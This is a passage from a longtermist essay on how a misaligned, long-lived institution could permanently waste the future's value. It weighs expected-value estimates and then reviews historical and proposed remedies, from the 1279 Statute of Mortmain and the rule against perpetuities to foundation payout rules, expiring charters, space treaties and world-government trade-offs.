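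The model's answer depends on how many factors it includes. Splitting freedom into political and personal freedom turns five factors into six and halves the expected value, although nothing in the world has changed. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, because a society careful enough to get one moral question right will probably do better on the others. If all five factors always took the same value, the expected value would be 1/6, or about 0.17. So the model illustrates well how one flaw could cause an enormous loss of value, but its figure of 0.03 is not a useful estimate.

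### How well other people would do

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he later raised this to nearly 10% and then settled on 5–10%. These estimates are judgements rather than calculations, and they imply a w of at most about 0.1, compared with 0.8 in the first example.

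The main reason for a low figure is that people's present agreement about what is good may not last. Almost everyone wants more health and wealth, because these help with nearly any goal. A rich and advanced society would have enough of both and would have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values pleasure might want minds in a state of pure bliss, which someone who values achievement would consider a waste. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot. They must still be close together after 10 metres each, but they could be far apart after 100 miles.

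Great wealth might make people more generous, since people can only enjoy spending so much on themselves. So far there is little sign of this among the very rich. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Some selfish wishes also have no limit, such as wanting ever more copies of oneself or a bigger monument than a rival's.

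Christiano's 2013 argument is more hopeful, but his figure is similar to MacAskill's. He guesses that the future might be 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, which amounts to a w of about 0.1 in the model. This guess assumes that people bargain successfully.

Christiano also suspected that altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Selfish people may build good lives for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many happy people as they could, or to make sure that the machines they build enjoy anything. If using all resources perfectly would be worth 1, altruists who use their 1% perfectly contribute 0.01. For this to be most of the total, everyone else must contribute less than 0.01 with the other 99%, so the whole future is worth less than 0.02.

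On this view, the loss depends heavily on whose resources an institution takes. More than half of the value would survive if the shipping company bought out every selfish owner and left the altruists' 1% alone, but more than half would be lost if it took only that 1% and wasted it. Christiano was still optimistic because he expected selection for patience to increase the altruists' share.

Crawford doubts that it would be enough for people with good values to control everything. They could still fail to pass those values on to their AI systems, or pass on values that they would have rejected after more thought. They might also come into conflict with aliens. Fanatics could fail in their aims as well, but Crawford argues that these failures don't cancel out, because there are many more ways for the future to go badly than well.

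If Crawford is right, w is lower than optimists think, so less value would be lost to a misaligned institution. Anyone who argues that institutional domination would be a great loss is relying on some optimism about everyone else.

### Trade between value systems

Groups with different values can sometimes all get most of what they want. Forethought gives the example of a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can get most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because other collectors would rather have his money. In *moral trade*, people make exchanges like this for ethical reasons. If one group were satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and another wanted as many happy beings as possible, the first could take our galaxy and the second all the others, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

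Trade could reduce the loss even if the shipping company owned most resources. Suppose half of all resources are asteroids and half are habitable planets, and the company owns 90% of each. It wants only metal from asteroids, while other people want only planets. They could trade their asteroids for its planets. The company would then have all the asteroids, and everyone else would have all the planets, ten times as many as before. A tough negotiator would keep some planets back to get better terms, but both sides gain from any such deal.

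Groups can also share the same resources. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. AI could help by making contracts easier to enforce and by finding deals that nobody would have thought of.

The prospects for trade are much worse if both sides hold linear views and care about the same things. A company that wanted as many freighters as possible would turn planets into steel, and would give up a planet only in return for at least as much metal. Forethought considers large gains from trade unlikely in such cases. It also notes that similar values can make trade harder. For example, people who worship rival gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

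This is a particular concern with institutions. Most people's personal wishes can be satisfied, but an institution instructed to enlarge its fleet has no point at which to stop. A church that wanted one cathedral in every town would be much easier to trade with than a company that always wanted another ship.

### Threats and concentrated power

People who can bargain can also make threats. If other people care about suffering and the company doesn't, it could threaten to fill its ships with suffering minds unless they hand over their planets. They would lose their resources by giving in, but the outcome may be even worse if they refuse and the company carries out the threat. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats of their own, which puts them at a disadvantage.

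Even a few such threats could destroy most of the value if bad things count for more than good things. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. With a weight of 10, using 1.25% of all resources to create suffering would cancel the 0.125 that the company's world was worth in the first example. Forethought says researchers have published very little about threats, partly because drawing attention to them might make them more common. The size of this danger is therefore mostly unknown, and it could be large enough to make trade harmful overall.

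Trade also requires that people with good values have something to trade. Suppose 1 person in 100 holds the right moral view. If ten people chosen at random controlled everything, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of them held it. With a thousand people, it would be almost certain. Rulers are not a random sample, however. Forethought also notes that any dictatorship gives up the gains from trade between moral views.

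A dominant institution also has no need to trade, because it can simply take what it wants. In the shipping company's world, other people keep their 10% only as long as the company respects their property. A government could prevent trade without taking anything. If a majority banned some activity it considered unnatural, a minority that valued the activity above everything else could not buy the right to do it at any price.

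*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that trade matters only in a narrow range of cases. Some people must hold the correct moral view, or nobody would bargain for it, but not everyone can hold it, or there would be no need to bargain. Those who hold it must also have a fair amount of power. The point is correct, although it doesn't seem especially improbable that some people will be right and have some power.

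### How much could be settled this century

These losses are permanent only if events lock in who controls which resources. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, which gives a rough idea of how much events might lock in.

Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The one-third reduction MacAskill expects, to about 0.17, would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer could put the odds at nearly 4 to 1, one way or the other. So he expects the odds to shift heavily this century but the outcome to remain uncertain. He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover, so more than a sixth of today's variance would depend on things such as who rules, how countries divide up space and what rights artificial minds have.

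The estimate doesn't show whether the future will get better or worse. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a change can permanently shape the future while making little difference to its expected value. Immortal rulers, for example, might entrench their mistakes or have time to learn from them.

### Comparing expected losses

A permanent loss can outweigh a risk of extinction even if it is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi give an example in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Governments could form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases this century from 1% to zero. But it would also be somewhat authoritarian and permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. Their formula for the overall change is

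(P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀)

where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K is the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and P₀ and K₀ are the same quantities without the new government. If K₀ is 1, the first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.05, so the world government does more harm than good.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a related forum post, replies that most lasting changes of this kind would leave less than 10% of the possible value, and so would be existential catastrophes anyway. That may be true of many changes to a whole civilisation's values. But an institution can hold any share of the world's resources, and the loss may be partial, as in the PepsiCo case.

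The same approach can compare institutional domination with extinction and AI takeover. The probabilities are invented for illustration: 2% for extinction, 10% for AI takeover and 10% for domination by an institution that controls 90% of resources. The loss in each row is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the fall in value from a world in which none of the three happens. Extinction and AI takeover both leave a value of 0. The figures are in thousandths of the value of the best future.

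| Assumptions | Extinction | AI takeover | Institutional domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others would do well (0.8), institution wastes (0.05) | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Others would do poorly (0.1), institution wastes (0.05) | 2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Others would do poorly (0.1), institution does harm (−0.2) | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Bounded view, others would do well, institution wastes | 20 | 100 | 13 |

Counting the civilisations that might replace us would reduce the loss in the extinction column. The loss in the takeover column would also be smaller if AI systems did some good with what they took, and larger if they did harm.

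In the first row, domination destroys 84% as much value as either of the other two outcomes would, so the ranking mostly reflects the invented probabilities. The losses in the second row are all much smaller because there was less value to lose. Domination comes last only on the bounded view, where the resources that other people keep are nearly enough to reach the maximum value.

Domination comes first only when the institution does harm, but a little harm is enough. If domination and AI takeover are equally likely and takeover leaves a value of 0, domination is worse on a linear view whenever v is below −w/9, which is −0.011 when w is 0.1. An institution would reach that threshold if it used about 1% of its resources to create suffering as bad as the best things are good, and wasted the rest.

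## Ways to limit or reverse institutional domination

A misaligned institution deprives the future of much of its value only if its goals diverge from people's, it accumulates resources, nobody corrects it and it lasts. Reliably preventing any one of these conditions would be enough to avoid that loss. Governments have the most experience with limiting accumulation, which English kings were already trying to do in the thirteenth century.

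### Owners that never die

A medieval lord earned part of his income when his tenants died. He could charge an heir for taking over the land, manage it while the heir was a child, and take it back if there was no heir. An abbey never died, so a lord whose tenant was an abbey got none of this income. Lawyers called land held this way *mortmain*, from the French for "dead hand".

In 1279 Edward I forbade religious houses, or anyone else, to acquire land that would pass into mortmain (permanent ownership by an institution). According to the text in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, if an abbey broke the law, its immediate lord had a year to seize the land for himself. If he didn't, the lord above him had six months, and so on up to the king. The lords who lost money from a breach could therefore profit by enforcing the law, an advantage most later remedies lack.

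Edward's government soon relaxed the ban. It issued its first licence to acquire land in mortmain within six months, as *The Mortmain Licensing System, 1280-1307* (2004) describes, and a bureaucracy grew up around the licences. Later kings increasingly used the licences to raise money. Religious houses also found a way round the ban. *Mortmain*, an old encyclopaedia article, explains that donors gave land to nominal owners, who had to pass the income to the monks. Parliament closed this loophole in 1391 with a statute, reprinted in *The Age of Equity*, that also extended the ban to guilds. But the device survived for other purposes and developed into the modern trust, so the ban helped to create the arrangement that Peter Thellusson later used to tie up his fortune.

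Nobody knows how much land the 1279 Statute of Mortmain kept out of the Church's hands. *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (1982) warns that the licences to give land to the Church are so hard to classify that two scholars would probably count different totals, though they should agree on the broad trends. It isn't clear that the Church was gaining land at a threatening rate in 1279. The law may have slowed later gifts, but it didn't take away the land monasteries already held.

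### The rule against perpetuities

Rich families wanted to keep their land together, as abbeys did. From 1285 an English landowner could *entail* an estate, so that it passed down the family for ever. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) describes how judges let heirs escape entails by deliberately losing a sham lawsuit, and how landowners' lawyers then prevented this by designing settlements under which no living adult fully owned the land.

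From the late seventeenth century, the courts developed a compromise called the *rule against perpetuities*. A gift of property is valid only if its recipients are certain to be known within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect. For example, a woman can leave a house to her living grandson for life and then to his children when they turn 21, but not to whichever descendant is alive in 2300. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the rule limits a trust to roughly a hundred years.

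A limit of this length would greatly constrain a patient owner. After a century of saving at the rates in the earlier example, the shipping company owns only about 7% of the world's wealth. If it then had to hand everything to people who spend at the ordinary rate, it would never own close to half of the world's wealth. But the rule doesn't limit how long a company or a charitable trust can last, so it restrains family dynasties much more than institutions.

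The rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last, restrains trusts less than it used to. In 1986 Congress changed the tax code so that people could put a fixed sum into a trust and keep it free of federal inheritance taxes for as long as state law allowed the trust to last. States then began to allow trusts to last for ever. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, counted twenty such states by the end of 2004. They compared states that had abolished the rule with states that had kept it, and estimated that abolition raised the trust assets reported in a state by about $6 billion, or 20%. In total, roughly $100 billion had moved to states that abolished the rule, a tenth of all the trust assets that banks reported.

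States gained this business only if they didn't tax the income of outsiders' trusts, so their treasuries earned nothing from it directly. The gains went to local banks and lawyers, who had lobbied for the change. Cronan reports that nearly two thirds of American jurisdictions have now weakened or repealed the rule, and that trust companies in South Dakota alone managed more than $367 billion at the end of 2020. The rule had lasted three centuries, but it failed once owners could move their money to a state without it.

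### Making foundations spend

A 1969 tax reform introduced a minimum payout for American private foundations, which is now 5% of assets a year. Most foundations treat this minimum as a target. JD Supra's *Show Me the Money* cites a survey in which foundations' stated spending rate averaged 5.1% in 2021.

The rule probably matters most after the founder dies. *The Quick Spending and the Dead* (2021) matched foundations' tax returns with records of their donors. When the last living donor died, administrative costs rose by about 12% relative to grants, and the share of assets spent each year fell by about 7%. This suggests that managers left to themselves prefer a larger, longer-lived foundation to making more grants.

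Foundations can meet the minimum payout without giving anything to a working charity, by moving money into a *donor-advised fund*. This is an account at a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's advice about grants. The law sets no minimum payout for these accounts, which held $326 billion in 2023 according to *Donor-Advised Funds Regulation* (2025). The Institute for Policy Studies' *Prospects for Increased Foundation Payout in 2026* favours closing this loophole but expects lobbying by large charities to prevent it. *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, published by the donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, says such transfers are legal but rare.

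A fixed percentage is also the wrong tool for limiting a foundation's share of the economy. If a foundation earns a return r while the economy grows at rate g, its share stays constant when it pays out

p = 1 − (1 + g)/(1 + r)

of its assets each year. With a 7% return and 4% growth, p is 2.8%, so the 5% rule makes foundations shrink relative to everyone else. If automation raised returns to 30% and growth to 10%, p would be about 15%, three times the legal minimum. A rule that tied the minimum to the gap between returns and growth would work in both worlds.

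### Breaking up companies

Competition law can break up a company, but the pieces may keep the same owners or merge again. When Standard Oil was broken up in 1911, its shareholders received shares in all 34 of the resulting companies. John D. Rockefeller therefore still owned about a quarter of each, and he grew much richer as their share prices rose. In 1984 the telephone monopoly AT&T gave up its local networks to seven regional companies, and competition then cut the price of long-distance calls. By the end of 2006, one of the seven had bought AT&T and three of the others, and had taken the AT&T name.

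American law also punishes unfair ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, not size. The shipping company could own power stations, farmland and mines without a monopoly in any of them, and if it had bought them with money saved over many years, it would have a good defence in court. Even a company that loses its case may not be broken up. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, but the following year he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google's search engine.

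These cases still did some good, since a company that expects a lawsuit may behave better. But all of them needed a state stronger than the company, and no court can break up a state that has grown too powerful.

### Charters that expire

Abolishing an institution is usually harder than leaving it alone, but an expiry date reverses this because supporters must win approval to keep it. In 1791 Congress chartered the Bank of the United States for twenty years. In 1811 its supporters needed a majority to renew the charter, and they lost by one vote in the House of Representatives and by the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, again for twenty years. That bank lent money to politicians and spent heavily against President Andrew Jackson, but Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832 and won re-election. It continued under a Pennsylvania charter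 and failed in 1841.

The American banks are some of the best evidence that people can close a powerful institution peacefully. But many economic historians think the country would have been better off with a central bank, and an expiry date threatens good institutions as much as bad ones. An expiry date also works only if the people who decide on renewal are independent of the institution. Parliament, for example, renewed the East India Company's charter several times while many of its members owned Company shares.

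### Votes for members and workers

Giving more people a vote in an institution helps only if those voters want what the public wants. At Volkswagen, as at other large German companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. A state government also holds a fifth of the shareholder votes. Yet in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The sales had benefited both workers and shareholders, and the people who breathed the fumes had no vote.

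Voters can also abandon the purpose they were supposed to protect. British building societies are lenders owned by their savers and borrowers. From 1989, the members of several large ones voted to turn them into ordinary banks, mostly in return for free shares or cash. None of those banks is still independent, and Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Workers' votes have a further weakness in the long run, because a fully automated company would have no workers to cast them.

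### Companies bound to a purpose

The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic show how hard it is to keep a promise when keeping it means losing investors or falling behind competitors. The same thing has happened outside the AI industry. Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, was proud of its certificate for meeting social and environmental standards. In 2017, two years after Etsy went public, investors complained about the company's costs. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff and let the certificate lapse.

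Companies controlled by foundations seem to be more stable than others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies of this kind replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. One likely reason is that outside shareholders can't outvote the foundation. The sample isn't random, though, and founders may have been more likely to put a company under a foundation's control if it was already sound.

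The same protection would also preserve a bad purpose. A foundation with an unbreakable majority and instructions to enlarge the fleet would closely resemble the shipping company. A purpose-bound company is therefore safest if an outside body, such as a court or a charity regulator, can change the purpose when it no longer makes sense.

### When organisations no longer need people

Most of these remedies rely on people obeying human judges, officials and voters. Kulveit and colleagues ask what could keep institutions responsive to people they no longer need. They first suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of big companies' major decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

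They also propose that governments limit AI directly by requiring a person to approve critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue AI generates to pay for human participation. They expect these limits to be only a temporary solution. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least say.

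Some American states have begun to restrict ownership by AI systems. A 2024 Utah law stops the state from recognising an AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. The A-corp, a 2026 proposal, would do the opposite by giving AI systems their own companies. The state measures would make it illegal for a foundation to appoint an AI as a trustee, but human trustees could still approve whatever the AI recommends. A stronger law would also require the trustees to be able to overrule the AI and run the foundation without it.

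Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening people's influence through faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. They doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it would leave the state more exposed to whatever shapes public opinion. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Aligning AI and institutions together

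The most ambitious proposal is *full-stack alignment*, from Edelman and colleagues. They want AI systems, companies, markets and governments to work from the same detailed record of what people care about. A *thick model of value* would include the reasons that votes, purchases and slogans leave out, so that a company could distinguish lasting values from cravings or party lines.

In one study, an AI interviewer asked Americans how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first gave an instruction, such as telling ChatGPT to quote the Bible to her. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, they mentioned things like whether she could talk to a mentor she trusted, which the researchers treated as values. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another,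 and the researchers combined the judgements into a map of which values people considered wiser in that situation. In a representative sample, 89% said the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest.

Edelman and colleagues want to build markets on such records. An AI intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay a company based on how much their lives improved by their own standards. A gym, for instance, would be paid for keeping its members fit rather than for memberships they forgot to cancel. Governments could also set higher taxes on businesses that don't benefit people, and AI representatives with a model of citizens' values could respond to new technology faster than a parliament.

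All of this requires someone to measure how well people's lives are going. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to measure something like meaningful work cheaply, how to stop companies from manipulating the measure, how to count benefits that depend on a whole community, or who should bear the risk when results take decades to appear. Like the teacher who drills pupils for a test, a company that earned money from its customers' reported sense of purpose might influence their answers if that were cheaper than improving their lives.

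A misaligned institution also has no reason to adopt the system. A gym might have to if its customers insisted, but the shipping company has no customers it needs to please. Full-stack alignment could therefore help to prevent institutional domination but do little to reverse it.

### Laws that have to be renewed

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that a government which kept expiring would be weak, and that nobody could rely on property or contracts as the date approached. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) revives Jefferson's idea for a world in which AI could enforce a law for ever. It proposes that any major new law or institution should lapse unless people vote to renew it. This could happen after 20 years, or after AI systems had done a certain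 amount of computation, in case AI speeds up change.

The model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

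Legislatures can also get into the habit of renewing powers that have expiry dates. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set expiry dates for 16 of the new surveillance powers. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because the two houses couldn't agree. A dominant institution that controlled the vote on renewal would renew its own powers every time.

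In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests using short commitments to reach a long period of reflection. The country leading in AI might pause its work for one month, which is much easier to agree on than a pause of decades, and then decide whether it needed longer. Or it might invite every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI. If a month wasn't enough, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then meet again. One reader pointed out that this process could gradually slide into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on. Another worried that people who oppose a long pause would resist even a short one if they knew it was meant to lead to a long one.

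Both objections seem right. A temporary constitution stays temporary only if the delegates could survive its expiry, so each country would need to keep enough independent power to leave.

### Rules for space

Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and at present they would probably go to whoever reached them first. Even within the solar system, a country or company that captured most of the Sun's output would have about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, and could use it to outgrow everyone else without using force.

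The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies, but it is unclear which private uses it allows, and American law lets companies keep what they extract. Forethought suggests that new space laws include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything there. Other limits could start automatically, for example once the space economy reached 1% the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule now because they think that point is far off.

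*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a treaty written today could get in the way of a better one that superintelligent AI would help to write later. An expiry date would partly solve this. Delaying settlement is easier to justify than dividing up the stars now, because it leaves that choice open. But a treaty binds only those who fear the consequences of breaking it, and a company already mining the asteroid belt with its own armed robots might not fear them.

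### Viatopia

These proposals keep options open without saying what people should eventually choose. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls their shared goal "viatopia", a state of society that is on course for a future close to the best possible one, whatever that turns out to be. A society might prepare for a good future without knowing what it looks like, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help.

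The essay contrasts aiming for a viatopia with designing a perfect society, which people have repeatedly got wrong, and with solving whichever problem is most urgent, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. Its provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. The list also includes keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time.

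The shipping company's world has several of these features. It is rich, peaceful and technically advanced, and catastrophe may be very unlikely. It fails because its people can't change its direction, which suggests that the ability to do so deserves much more weight than the other features.

The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. This is awkward, because a misaligned institution also seeks that stability for itself.

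### The guardian's dilemma

Hanson objects to the long reflection because it needs a strong central body, which could impose a lock-in of its own. The same objection applies to any other remedy that needs such a body. He prefers decentralised competition, and in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he suspects that many people want central control because they are sure their own values are best and fear those values would lose an open contest. He also doubts that expert debate has changed values much in the past, so he expects less benefit from the long reflection than MacAskill does.

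MacAskill argues for some central limits because competition doesn't reward good values. If nobody restrains it, the ideologies that produce the strongest armies may suppress all the others. He suggests that international rules could stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from dominating a market.

Suppose a strong world body would prevent nine out of ten bad lock-ins but have a 5% chance of causing one itself, while a weaker body would prevent only half but have a 1% chance of causing one. The table gives the total risk of a bad lock-in for two invented levels of danger.

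| Risk with no guardian | With the weak body | With the strong body |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 15.9% | 7.9% |

The strong body is the best choice when the danger is large but makes matters worse when it is small. This may explain much of the disagreement. Hanson, for example, doubts that a quick takeover is likely, so he sees little reason to risk creating a guardian.

Some protections can be stable without giving anyone much power. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any majority, however large, from abolishing human dignity, democracy or the federal system. Its drafters remembered that parliament had voted in 1933 to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The court that guards these principles has no army, and its 16 judges each serve a single term of up to 12 years. It can block laws but can't run the country, so it is much closer to the weak body in the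 table.

Courts depend on officials and police officers who obey their rulings. If AI systems did the work of those people, the protection courts provide would depend on the systems' instructions. Forethought therefore recommends building AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it.

The dilemma could arise before anyone decides to create a guardian. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed, and if that AI soon did nearly all the world's work, the board would in effect decide everything else. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or one leading country with power divided among several companies.

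Countries outside the leading project have some power to insist on this, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make chips or machinery that the project would need. They would have to use that power early, since it would disappear once the project could build its own factories.
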